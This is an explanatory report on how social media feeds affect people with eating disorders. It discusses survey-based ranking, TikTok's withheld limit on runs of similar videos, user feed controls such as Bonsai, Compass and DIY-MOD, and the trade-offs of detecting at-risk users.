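Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a change to Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. The app asks randomly chosen viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. A small model learns to predict these ratings, and the feed modestly boosts videos with high predicted ratings and moves those with low ones down. Of the videos identified as a match, 48.3% were correct under Meta's earlier rules of thumb, compared with 63.2% under the new model.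 In a test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, also at Meta, asked people how likely they were to come back to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. The answers predicted next-day return better than engagement or questions about interest or time well spent. When the platform spent 14 days ranking posts by predicted answers, engagement, return visits and measures of content quality all improved. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a seven-day test on a short-video platform, in which people also watched more and stayed longer. The paper presents this as a sign of "sustained user value", but a week is too short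 to establish that.

A company can therefore give survey answers more weight without losing engagement. Whether Nora benefits depends on what the survey asks. A diet video matches her interests in the sense Facebook asks about, and before her treatment she would have said she was very likely to return for more. Asking whether the video was worth her time would suit her better now that she wants to recover.

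The prediction may also be wrong for Nora in particular. Meta's survey model uses the main system's predictions of behaviour as inputs. Suppose 70% of the people who seem likely to finish a diet video would call it worth their time. A model that relied mainly on that pattern would put Nora's chance at 0.7, not the 0.3 in the table, and the diet video would win by 1.54 to 1.30. Finishing a video is a fair sign that most people would call it worth their time, but not that Nora would, and she might have to answer a lot of surveys before the model learned this.

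### What did Twitter users say they wanted?

The Twitter study mentioned earlier, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, avoided the problem of prediction by asking people about every post. In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also obtained the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants went through all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

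Readers rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall than the newest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that followed people's answers. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. The tweets in this feed were less angry, less partisan and happier, but partisanship fell mostly because the feed dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility fell because the feed removed attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

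Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores, and the simulation broke ties at random. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead greatly reduced hostility towards the other side without pushing people further towards their own side's content.

Nora's answers could have a similar side effect. She might reject a frank recovery video because it upset her and approve of a diet video because it calmed her. A tie-break could help here too, without overriding any of her answers. Among videos she rates equally, the feed could choose the one less likely to encourage disordered eating.

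Nobody has used the simulated Twitter feed day to day, and its tweets came from a pool of only about twenty, half of them picked for engagement. With a larger pool, people might have found civil tweets from the other side that they wanted to read.

### Five rankings over six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed what people actually saw. Their browser extension intercepted the top 30 to 50 posts that Facebook, Reddit or X had chosen and sent them to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before they appeared on screen. The researchers randomly gave 9,386 people either the ordinary feeds or one of five alternatives, in an experiment that ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election:

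- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and moved down insults and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced them with posts that a language model expected supporters of both parties to value.
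- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 credible outlets, on topics that matched the person's interests.

Taken together, the alternatives reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points. Wellbeing didn't change detectably, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 standard deviations).

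The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings accounted for most of that decline. Both brought in posts from accounts that people hadn't chosen to follow, and may have displaced posts they cared about. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's summary, adds that the team hadn't really tried out the rankings on users beforehand, and that news about the other side may simply be "a downer". The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranking reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations with no significant decline in experience, although the study was too small to distinguish reliably between the five rankings. This is a reason to be careful about inserting recovery videos that Nora hasn't asked for, however good they are.

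We can't learn much more than that about body image from the experiment. The rankings were designed around political conflict, and a tool that detects insults wouldn't flag a silent video of someone inspecting her body. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, while people mostly use social media on their phones, so much of what participants saw stayed the same. The wellbeing result is an average over people who weren't selected for illness, so it could hide a large effect on a small group.

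### What does each change cost?

The alternative rankings did show that a feed can change for months without driving people away. Participants spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit each day and a little more on X, for reasons the team couldn't explain. Published results from platforms are also mostly mild:

| Change | Where and for how long | Effect on engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly newest-first order | Facebook and Instagram, three months in 2020 | Time spent down 20% and 10% |
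| Lowering "trashy" videos | YouTube, three months | Viewing time down 0.5% after three weeks, then up |
| Removing measures of quality | Facebook, two years | Posts seen up 0.4% after a month, activity down after two years |
| Predicted match with interests | Facebook Reels, length not given | Total engagement up 5.2% |
| Predicted intention to return | A Meta platform, 14 days | Up |
| Predicted questionnaire answers | A short-video platform, seven days | Viewing time and time in the app up |
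| Five alternative rankings | Desktop computers, six months | Facebook down 0.37 minutes a day, Reddit down 0.20, X up 0.32 |

Newest-first order reduced engagement by far more than any other change. It also raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, probably because the usual ranking included measures of quality as well as engagement.

The published results for survey answers probably understate how much engagement is lost by ranking on them, because companies choose which tests to publish and rarely launch a change that reduces engagement. Longer viewing can also leave Nora worse off, as in the two-selves model, and none of these tests measured anyone's eating or sleep.

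Changes aimed at a small group can affect that group a lot while reducing a platform's total viewing only slightly. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* cites work by Singh and colleagues on a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" content for the 5% of users who saw the most of it, rather than for the average user. If those users watched as much as everyone else, and such a change cut their viewing by 4%, the platform's total viewing would fall by only 0.2%. The workshop's participants also found narrow aims more achievable. One platform could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but struggled to raise general wellbeing.

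### TikTok's limit on similar videos

TikTok has tried something close to what Nora needs. In December 2021, it announced it was testing ways to avoid recommending runs of videos that are harmless in small numbers but could be a problem when watched one after another. Axios' *TikTok tackles filter bubbles* (2021) gives extreme dieting videos as an example.

The announcement didn't mention that some users would go without the change. This holdout group, mentioned earlier, was some 15 million people, or about 10% of TikTok's US users. Bloomberg Businessweek revealed it on 4 August 2026, drawing on an internal review that TikTok wrote in March 2023 and later handed over in litigation. The review remains under a court seal, so outsiders can't check the reporting against it. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026), a follow-up by the same reporter, quotes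 TikTok's staff as calling the decision "a delicate balance" between safety and measuring the effect on daily active users. The test ran for up to a year, according to Stanciuc.

The internal review concerned a 16-year-old boy who entered the comparison group on 25 January 2022 and died by suicide within a month. He had seen 7,563 videos in his last two weeks. TikTok's reviewers found that 73% dealt with sadness or personal struggles without breaking its rules, and almost 10% broke them. TikTok told Bloomberg it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users" and pointed to the systems and teams that remove rule-breaking content. But removal would not have affected the 73%, and the withheld change was meant to break up runs of permitted videos.

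Comparing the two groups could show how far the change reduced such runs in general, though one boy's feed can't show whether it would have made a difference to him. Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked TikTok to provide the results of that comparison by 1 September, in a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026). The European Commission has since reached the preliminary view that TikTok's methods of varying the feed don't work (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

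### Was it wrong to withhold the change?

There are good reasons to test a safety measure before relying on it. The alternative rankings for Facebook, Reddit and X were well intended and reviewed by experts, but people still reported slightly worse experiences. A limit on diet videos might do nothing, or the videos that replace them might be just as bad. Without a comparison group, TikTok could keep assuring parents that the limit worked even if it didn't. Nobody had the protection before 2021, so a delay would have left the comparison group no worse off than before. Even the senators, who call the decision "depraved", accept that testing for effectiveness is common practice.

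The argument about delay works only if people in the group never had the protection. Stanciuc writes that TikTok kept them on the old version, but Carville writes that it switched the protection off. The boy joined the group more than a month after TikTok's announcement, so he may have had the protection and lost it, which would be harder to defend than a delay.

Doctors also withhold treatments in trials, but normally only when experts don't know whether the treatment helps, the patients have agreed to take part, and someone independent can stop the trial if one group does much worse. TikTok reportedly didn't tell users that it was withholding the protection, and the group included minors. According to the reports, the company wanted to know whether the safer feed would reduce use of the app. That uncertainty doesn't justify withholding the protection, because it gives no reason to think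 that people might be just as safe without it.

The group was also much larger than TikTok needed to measure an average effect. To detect a difference of d standard deviations between a small group and a vastly larger one, researchers need n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² people in the small group. For a difference of 0.01 standard deviations, that is about 78,000 people, or roughly 0.5% of the 15 million. Shopifreaks' *TikTok kept 10% of US users out of its 2021 filter bubble* (2026), a newsletter's summary of the Bloomberg story, says TikTok's own document recommended shrinking the group to below 1%. Studying a rare harm such as relapse could justify a larger group, but only if the company measured that harm.

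TikTok had a case for a small, brief test, but a poor one for a test this large that lasted up to a year. Leaving out everyone under 18 would have removed the most obvious objection, but TikTok would then have learned nothing about the users who may need the protection most. A better design would have first measured whether a limit shortens runs of similar videos, which should be clear within days, long before anyone's health is likely to change. If it did, TikTok could have given the limit to everyone and compared a strict version with a looser one to study its effect on wellbeing. That way, everyone in the test would have had some limit.

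## Can users steer their own feeds?

A limit on similar videos works without any action from Nora. But she knows why she watches diet videos, which viewing records don't show. Platforms give her several ways to act on that knowledge, from a button that rejects one video to a written description of the whole feed she wants.

### From a button to a sentence

The weakest control is "not interested", which gives the system a single example of something unwanted. According to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, the system then "will attempt to filter out similar content", but similarity is hard to define. If Nora rejects a video of a woman describing her diet over lunch, she might see fewer videos about diets, fewer showing lunch or fewer by women.

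Blocking words is more precise. TikTok users can block up to 100, and The Jerusalem Post reports that the software now blocks synonyms too. But a silent diet video with no caption could still get through, and blocking the name of her illness would also remove recovery videos. One interviewee in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) had this problem with the word "epilepsy". Blocking it would keep out flashing images that can cause seizures, but also conversations in which people with epilepsy support each other.

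A reset, such as TikTok's "Refresh your feed", goes further. The option appears in *Control your scroll*, a guide from Netsafe, New Zealand's online safety organisation. A reset would clear Nora's diet videos along with the recovery videos from strangers. If she then slowed down for the next diet video, the old pattern could return.

People can also use sliders on TikTok to see more or less of about a dozen topics, including food and drink, according to Engadget's *TikTok is making it easier to control what is (and isn't) in your 'For You' feed*. The company warns that the sliders "won't eliminate any topics entirely". If Nora turned down food and drink, she would probably lose some cooking videos she enjoys, and diet videos that TikTok classed as fitness might stay.

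Switching to another ranking avoids relying on software to recognise content. Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* explains that people on Instagram can choose to see only reels (short videos) from accounts they follow, newest first. That would keep strangers' diet videos out of Nora's feed, but she would also stop discovering new recovery accounts.

The most powerful controls take instructions in ordinary language, and nearly all of them are new. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced that people could type in topics they wanted to see more or less of. The tool started with reels in December 2025 and has covered the whole app for English speakers worldwide since June 2026. It also summarises the topics that currently shape a person's feed, so Nora could see whether dieting was among them.

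Threads, Meta's text-based app, introduced a tool for making requests about one's feed in February 2026 and a newer version in June, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026). The early requests were public, but NDTV reports that the newer ones are private and last one, three or seven days. Facebook followed in October with a chatbot prompt for adding and removing interests (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*).

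YouTube is testing a separate feed that people create by describing what they want, such as guided meditations under ten minutes long to help them unwind after work. The test covers only English speakers in the US. Each person can have one such feed, and the description expires after 30 days without use. People who have paused or deleted their viewing history can't use it, according to PPC Land's *YouTube lets viewers build their own feed with a text prompt*. That could exclude someone who deleted her history to get rid of diet videos.

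### Do the buttons work?

Two older tests of YouTube's buttons reached very different results. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation recruited more than 20,000 volunteers and randomly varied what happened when they rejected a video. Compared with a button that did nothing, "not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, and "don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), Liu, Wu and Resnick used simulated users that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. "Not interested" removed 88% of it from the home page.

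The simulated users repeatedly pressed the same button and did little else. Mozilla's volunteers kept watching YouTube as usual, and may have watched some of what they had rejected. Nora is more like the volunteers. Both tests show how YouTube worked at the time. YouTube may have changed its buttons since then, and neither test covered written requests.

More recent testimony is also mixed. One of Rashed and Jahanbakhsh's interviewees stopped using TikTok's "show less" option because it seemed to bring more of the same. In another study, one person found that "not interested" worked well on Twitter, while a second asked Twitter for less of something and noticed no change. Neither could know what their feeds would have looked like without those requests. An auditor could find out for Instagram's typed topics with the before-and-after counts from Nora's evaluation plan.

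### How a request becomes a feed

*Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds feeds from written requests. It works on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply their own feeds. For example, Nora might write, "Show me people talking honestly about recovery, and ordinary cooking. Nothing about losing weight."

A language model turns Nora's request into a list of sources, such as accounts and search terms, and a list of criteria. Each criterion has a strength, from "strongly preferred" to "never shown", and Nora can edit both lists. The software then collects up to 100 posts per source from the past four days.

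Next, a language model scores every post from 0 to 10 against her criteria. Posts she strongly prefers get 8 or more, and those on subjects she didn't mention get 3 or 4. The software deletes anything that scores 0. It ranks the remaining posts separately by relevance, recency and popularity, gives each post points for its place in each ranking, and adds the points using weights that Nora chooses. With three posts left, first place might be worth 3 points and last place 1. (The posts and weights are invented.)

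| Post | Relevance | Recency | Popularity | Total if relevance counts for 60% | Total if relevance counts for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery story | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Cooking post | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Gardening post | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Recency and popularity share the remaining weight equally. At a weight of 60%, the cooking post comes first because it is newer and more popular, but at 80% the recovery story comes first. A weight-loss post that the model scored 0 would appear in neither feed, however popular it was.

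Nora's viewing time doesn't affect any of this, so she could pause on an upsetting post without getting more like it. Similarly, one participant in the Bonsai trial valued being able to like a post to show support without asking for more like it.

The model makes mistakes, however. Seven people checked 420 posts against users' written requests and judged 70% relevant or better, but thought 7% should have been excluded because the user had asked not to see such posts. The checkers had only the requests to judge by, so they could have missed other posts that would have bothered the users.

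The trial had no comparison group and involved 15 Bluesky users, who had the system for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025. Some participants could do things that keyword filters had failed to do, such as follow researchers' work without seeing their political posts. Four kept refining their feeds and thought the effort worthwhile, and five were content with roughly what they got at first. The other six were disappointed by their first feed and either gave up or built a different one.

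Several participants struggled to put their wishes into words. One compared the difficulty to that of the American judge who couldn't define pornography but knew it when he saw it. All but one of the participants were academics, who write for a living, so other people may find it even harder.

### Prompts during browsing

Some Bonsai participants wanted to point to examples instead of describing their preferences. Compass, the browser extension for YouTube's short videos, lets people do both. It keeps a short list of what each preference covers. When a video might or might not fit a preference, Compass prompts the viewer to decide, and a language model revises the list to match the answer. If someone dislikes a video after watching several like it, Compass suggests a new preference. It also occasionally summarises what the person has been watching.

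Compass then uses YouTube's reliance on behaviour to the viewer's advantage. If fewer than 6% of the videos in the past 48 hours match something the person wants, the software searches for suitable videos and plays and likes them in a background tab, which YouTube's system records as interest. Compass can also insert wanted videos directly and remove unwanted ones before they appear.

Barua and colleagues tested Compass with 15 people, most aged 18 to 24, over ten days. Participants did up to five half-hour sessions on a computer. Eight used Compass, and seven used a version that filtered out unwanted videos but left them to revise their preferences and request further changes themselves.

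| Measure | Compass | Comparison group | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of videos that matched what people wanted | 49.3% | 20.3% | Yes |
| Share of viewing time spent on such videos | 58.7% | 21.0% | Yes |
| Share of videos that matched what people wanted to avoid | 6.5% | 19.0% | No |
| Changes to existing preferences, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 | Yes |

People who used Compass also felt more in control of their feeds. They rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but those two differences weren't statistically significant. The lack of significance tells us little because there were only seven or eight people in each group. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large.

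The 49.3% figure also warrants some caution. The software that identified matching videos used much the same method that Compass used to choose them, so it could have counted Compass's mistakes as matches. Compass's lead also shrank during the trial, because the comparison group's feeds improved by about six percentage points per session while Compass's stayed level. A longer trial might have found a smaller gap.

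The third row matters most for Nora. The difference is in the right direction, but both versions were already removing unwanted videos, and it could be due to chance. Compass also judges a video from its title, description, similar details and three still images, without using its audio, so it could mistake a video of someone inspecting her body for one about clothes.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, tried out a control that would address Nora's problem more directly. They made a clickable mock-up of TikTok with sliders for how much each kind of data should count, so Nora could turn down her viewing behaviour and turn up her stated interests. An icon on each video showed which kind of data had contributed most, and a diary showed how her past actions had changed her recommendations.

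In single sessions, 19 people explored the imitation app and discussed it with the researchers. The features helped them understand why an app might recommend something and how their own actions could affect what it recommends. But the sliders weren't connected to a live feed, so the study can't show whether moving them would give anyone better videos.

### Changing a post for one person

All of these controls either show a post or hide it. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh built a browser extension, DIY-MOD, that alters posts instead. One of the people they interviewed was recovering from binge-eating disorder and found that pictures of food set off cravings. He wanted to see photos of his friends, but these usually showed them around a table. With DIY-MOD, he could keep the photo and have the software paint out the food, blur it or redraw it in the style of an Impressionist painting, while everyone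 else still saw the original.

The user describes what to avoid, and the software asks questions to narrow it down. When a matching post arrives, a language model predicts which three alterations would suit that person best. The software makes all three, and a model scores them on how natural they look, how much of the meaning they preserve, how safe the person is likely to feel, and whether they trivialise something serious. Every altered post has a label, and the user can click to see the original.

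Fifteen people used DIY-MOD on Reddit for about an hour each, and 12 of them later compared pairs of altered posts. Many felt more in control, though there was no comparison group. Their preferences depended on the post. One woman wanted a random picture of an injured animal covered completely, but chose a painted version for a news story she had been following. Blurring sometimes backfired because people became curious about what was underneath. For someone already drawn to diet videos, blurring one could be worse than leaving it out of the feed.

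The method suits posts in which the upsetting part is incidental. A diet video is about dieting throughout, so there would be little left to keep, and DIY-MOD handles only text and still images. Removing food from friends' photos could also hinder treatment for eating disorders, which often involves facing feared foods gradually, because a feed without meals might make avoidance easier. Someone in treatment could agree with her therapist on which pictures to soften and for how long.

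### What if hardly anyone uses the controls?

TikTok users have filtered over 200 million keywords, according to The Jerusalem Post. That figure could still be consistent with platform staff's estimate that very few people use controls. If TikTok has a billion users and those who filter words block ten each, only about 2% of users filter any.

Part of the reason may be that people have to leave the feed to find the controls. In the Compass trial, the seven people in the comparison group made only one change to an existing preference between them, and one forgot that the system existed. The eight people with Compass made 92 changes, 73 without leaving the feed. Instagram has been testing shortcuts that let people reach its topic controls while browsing (Mangalam, 2026, *Instagram is testing a more convenient way to tune recommendations*). The Next Web (2026) leaves open whether these will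 make much difference. Even with Compass, people swiped past 72% of the prompts.

Most people never change a setting, so a feed's default behaviour matters more than the controls it offers. A platform could limit runs of similar videos for everyone and let people lift the limit for topics they choose. The marathon runner who wants fifty running videos a week would have to change a setting, while Nora would get the limit without doing anything. That seems right, because an unwanted limit is a small nuisance to him, but having no limit could set her back.

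### Who has to do the work?

Feed controls require the most work from the people with the least energy to do it. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh call the effort of avoiding upsetting content the "manual labor of safety". One interviewee with a severe phobia kept removing and restoring accounts depending on how much risk she could tolerate that day. Another stayed offline altogether after a miscarriage.

Written requests mean fewer presses, but the Bonsai participants who put in more effort generally got better feeds. If the same is true of people with eating disorders, those well enough to keep refining their requests will benefit most. None of the trials of Bonsai, Compass or the imitation TikTok specifically recruited people who were ill.

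Other people could help users steer their feeds. DIY-MOD lets users export their filters, so a member of a support group could share a set she had spent weeks improving. Participants liked the idea of sharing with relatives and close friends, but some worried about what strangers would think of their filters. Barua and colleagues suggest that a trusted person could shape a feed on someone's behalf, as a parent might for a child. For an adult like Nora, this should require her consent, which she should be able to withdraw.

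A platform could also work with clinicians and people who have recovered from eating disorders to create a one-tap setting that reduces diet content. If it were called something like "less about food and bodies", many people without an eating disorder would choose it too, so turning it on would reveal little about anyone's health.

How long a request lasts also affects how much work users must do. A Threads request lasts a week at most, so someone who wanted to avoid a subject for a year would have to ask at least 52 times, including in the weeks when they felt worst. Requests to keep a subject out of a feed could instead last until the user cancels them.

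### What if Nora asks for diet videos?

A person who is ill can use the same tools to get more of what harms her. In a bad week, Nora might type "weight loss" into Instagram's list of topics to see more of. In its announcement, Instagram doesn't name any topics it would refuse. Even if it refused that one, she could ask for "healthy eating", which is a sensible request from most people. Compass could be worse for her than an ordinary feed, because the software would search for and like such videos whenever they became scarce.

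Nora could search for diet videos even if she couldn't ask for them in her feed, but a standing request removes the effort of searching, and that effort had helped one of Beat's respondents to stop. A platform could therefore let anyone search for weight-loss videos without filling anyone's feed with them, and it would not have to guess who was ill. This would inconvenience the colleague whose doctor has told him to lose weight, though he could still follow accounts that help him.

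Nora could also protect herself in advance by blocking diet content on a good day and setting a waiting period, such as 24 hours, before anyone using her account could lift the block. If she tried to lift it ten times in a year and changed her mind within a day on eight of those occasions, the delay would prevent eight lapses and make her wait a day the other two times.

But even a limit Nora sets herself lets her earlier choices restrict her later ones, and the earlier choices aren't always wiser. She might recover, take up running and find that an old block hides the training videos she wants. A block she can lift after a delay would handle this better than a permanent one. In a bad week, she could also block every recovery account and set a long waiting period, and the software couldn't detect that she would regret it.

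Asking Nora to confirm each block would help. A new block could take effect immediately but stay easy to remove until she confirmed it at least a week later. She could then block the recovery accounts after a bad evening and undo it the next morning. If she still wanted the diet videos gone after a week, she could confirm that block, and the waiting period would begin to apply.

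## Should a feed identify vulnerable users in order to protect them?

Waiting periods and confirmed blocks can help Nora now that she wants less diet content. A year before her treatment she wanted more of it, so she wouldn't have set up either. A platform that wanted to protect her at that point had three options. It could give everyone the same protection, such as a limit on similar videos. It could protect people who ask, or who belong to a clearly defined group such as under-18s. Or it could estimate from people's behaviour who is at risk and change only their feeds.

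The second option would have missed her, because she was an adult and wouldn't have asked. It is still popular with lawmakers. In November 2026, the European Commission proposed a consumer law that would let people switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). Domínguez de Olazábal objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. This objection is especially strong for eating disorders, because the illness can stop people from wanting to ask.

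### Who counts as vulnerable?

Laws on online services mostly define vulnerability by personal characteristics. *Vulnerable by Design* (Nyhan, Griffith and colleagues, 2024) reviewed several of these laws, including the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. It found categories such as age, disability, race and sexual orientation, but no explicit mention of people with eating disorders.

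A severe eating disorder may count as a disability, but that helps only if somebody has recognised the illness. Many people have no diagnosis, and some see their symptoms as self-discipline. Age is easier to establish but misses adults, including all the women in the British interviews about TikTok. Fixed categories also ignore that a person's vulnerability can change over time and differ between kinds of content. Nora may be able to watch a diet video safely in June but not in September, and she may be no more susceptible than anyone else to gambling advertisements.

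The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would define vulnerability more loosely. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), current law refers to "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". The new test would cover disability, age, credulity and any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. A relapse could count as such a circumstance. But a court can apply the test after the fact, with evidence about one person, while a feed has to choose videos for millions of people in real time.

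Nyhan and colleagues prefer to look at the system's design. They draw on the legal theorist Martha Fineman, who argues that vulnerability is part of being human and not a trait of certain groups. On this view, months of repetitive recommendations can make almost anyone vulnerable, which is a reason to change the feed for everyone. It is still necessary to ask who is at greatest risk, though, because an amount of diet content that is safe for most people may still harm Nora.

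### Inferring risk from behaviour

To build a detector, researchers usually collect posts from people clinicians judge to be ill and from people they have no reason to think are ill. A model then learns which features separate the two groups. *Characterization of Anorexia Nervosa on Social Media* (2021) examined Twitter users' vocabulary, pictures and contacts, and how much they posted at weekends and at night. Twitter supplied no medical records, ages or locations, so the researchers had to infer this information, and a mistake in one inference could carry into the next.

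Detectors can also follow a person over time. *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2022* (2025) describes an entry in a competition where software reads people's posts in order and tries to spot signs of problem gambling as early as possible. Another task was to measure how severe signs of eating disorders were. Waiting for more posts makes a detector more accurate but leaves the person unprotected for longer.

Many people who use video feeds post little or nothing, so a platform would have to rely more on searches, viewing time and late-night use. These signals are ambiguous, as Nora's viewing of diet videos shows.

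### Changing whom people follow

Ramírez-Cifuentes and colleagues tested a full system of this kind in a 2025 *PLOS ONE* study. It identifies people at risk from anorexia and changes the accounts that a platform suggests they follow. The study focused on people in the "contemplation" stage, who know they have a problem but are undecided about changing.

The researchers started with a year of Spanish-language tweets, up to December 2018. Two clinicians reviewed 171 people with anorexia who weren't yet in treatment and agreed that 56 were at the contemplation stage. The researchers added 498 randomly chosen users for comparison and trained a model on the words and short phrases each group used. They tested it on 17 people at the contemplation stage and 150 others. Its scores imply that it found 16 of the 17 and wrongly flagged one of the 150.

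A second model estimated how likely an account was to be harmless. It recognised about 52 of 55 harmless accounts, but also passed about 14 of 76 harmful ones. The system then ranked possible suggestions by a formula:

Score = harmlessness × average of (shared interests, shared contacts)

Suppose a dieting account scores 0.8 for shared interests, 0.6 for shared contacts and 0.2 for harmlessness. Its total is the harmlessness score multiplied by the average of the other two, or 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. A music account that scores 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9 on the same measures gets 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.315 and ranks higher. The system also reserved some places for recovery accounts that the researchers had already checked, such as treatment centres and psychologists.

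For the main test, the researchers chose 20 Twitter users who seemed clearly to be at the contemplation stage. Three annotators judged which of 20 suggested accounts each person would follow. The researchers compared their system with a simpler recommender that ranked accounts only by shared interests.

| Share of the 20 suggestions | Ordinary recommender | Safer recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful accounts | 86% | 31% |
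| Harmless accounts | 14% | 69% |
| Harmful accounts the person would probably follow | 55% | 17% |
| Harmless accounts the person would probably follow | 3% | 24% |

Harmless suggestions rose from 14% to 69%. That is an increase of 55 percentage points, or nearly five times as many, not the 55% increase reported in the paper's summary. People would probably follow fewer of the suggestions overall, 41% instead of 58%. A company would notice that fall in engagement first, although it came entirely from harmful accounts.

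The researchers also examined Twitter's own suggestions, using 20 test accounts that followed harmful and harmless accounts in the same proportions as real users at this stage. About 81% of the accounts those users followed were harmful, and none were recovery accounts. About 74% of Twitter's suggestions were harmful, and 1% were recovery accounts. Twitter was therefore suggesting roughly the same mix of accounts that people already followed, with little that might lead them elsewhere.

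Then 22 patients from a recovery centre said which suggestions they would have followed at the contemplation stage. They chose 20% of the safer system's 15 suggestions, 17% of the ordinary recommender's and 24% of a list made up only of harmful accounts. The differences are small, which suggests that harmless accounts can compete for people's interest. Music was one of the patients' main interests, and it may lead people away from diet content more easily than the topic of recovery does.

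But no one used the system on a live platform, and the study didn't measure anyone's health. Annotators had to guess what the Twitter users would do, and the patients had to remember how they felt when they were more ill. The system would have missed Nora both before and after she sought help, because the researchers excluded people who didn't recognise their problem and people already in treatment.

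The definition of harm raises another difficulty. The researchers labelled all 171 people with anorexia as harmful contacts because they considered them likely to share content that encourages the illness. This may be a reasonable precaution for each person who receives suggestions, but a platform that applied it widely would make ill people harder for others, including supportive friends, to find.

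### Why most flags would be wrong

A detector's accuracy in a small test can be misleading because eating disorders are uncommon. Suppose a platform has a million users, 2% of whom have an eating disorder, and a detector flags 80% of them and 5% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an eating disorder | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Doesn't have one | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
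| Total | 65,000 | 935,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 16,000 of the 65,000 flags, about one in four, are correct. Unaffected people outnumber affected people 49 to 1, so even a low error rate among them produces most of the flags.

The Twitter detector did much better in its test, where one person in ten was at the contemplation stage. If one user in a thousand were at that stage and the detector kept the same error rates, it would find about 940 people per million and wrongly flag about 6,700, so only one flag in eight would be right. Its false alarm rate is also uncertain, because one error among 150 people is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%. The comparison group was made up of random Twitter users, few of whom would have talked like someone with anorexia. A real platform also has dietitians, athletes, worried parents and people who have recovered, who are easier to mistake for someone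 who is ill.

Errors may also affect some groups more than others. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied AI chatbots, which also have to recognise risk. They put 97 questions from an online eating disorder forum to three models, with and without a short profile of the person asking. Explicit signs of an eating disorder in the profile made the answers safer by 10 to 14 points out of 100, so the models had often not responded to the signs in the question itself. Safety also varied with the race, gender and, above all, body size in the profile. The pattern fitted the stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin white women.

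If a feed's detector had the same bias, its average accuracy could hide it. A detector that catches 80% of vulnerable users might catch 95% of those who fit the stereotype and 65% of an equally large group who don't. People in the second group already have trouble getting help. One man told Shrestha and colleagues that he had felt ashamed to use support services because they seemed designed for young women.

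### What should happen after a flag?

A platform can accept many wrong flags if its response is mild. Suppose that breaking up runs of diet videos gives each person with an eating disorder 1 unit of benefit and slightly annoys each unaffected person, a loss of 0.02 units. If the platform does this only for flagged users, it helps 16,000 people who are ill and annoys 49,000 who are not, for a net gain of 16,000 − 49,000 × 0.02 = 15,020 units. If it does this for everyone, it helps all 20,000 people who are ill but annoys 980,000 others, for a net gain of only 400 units.

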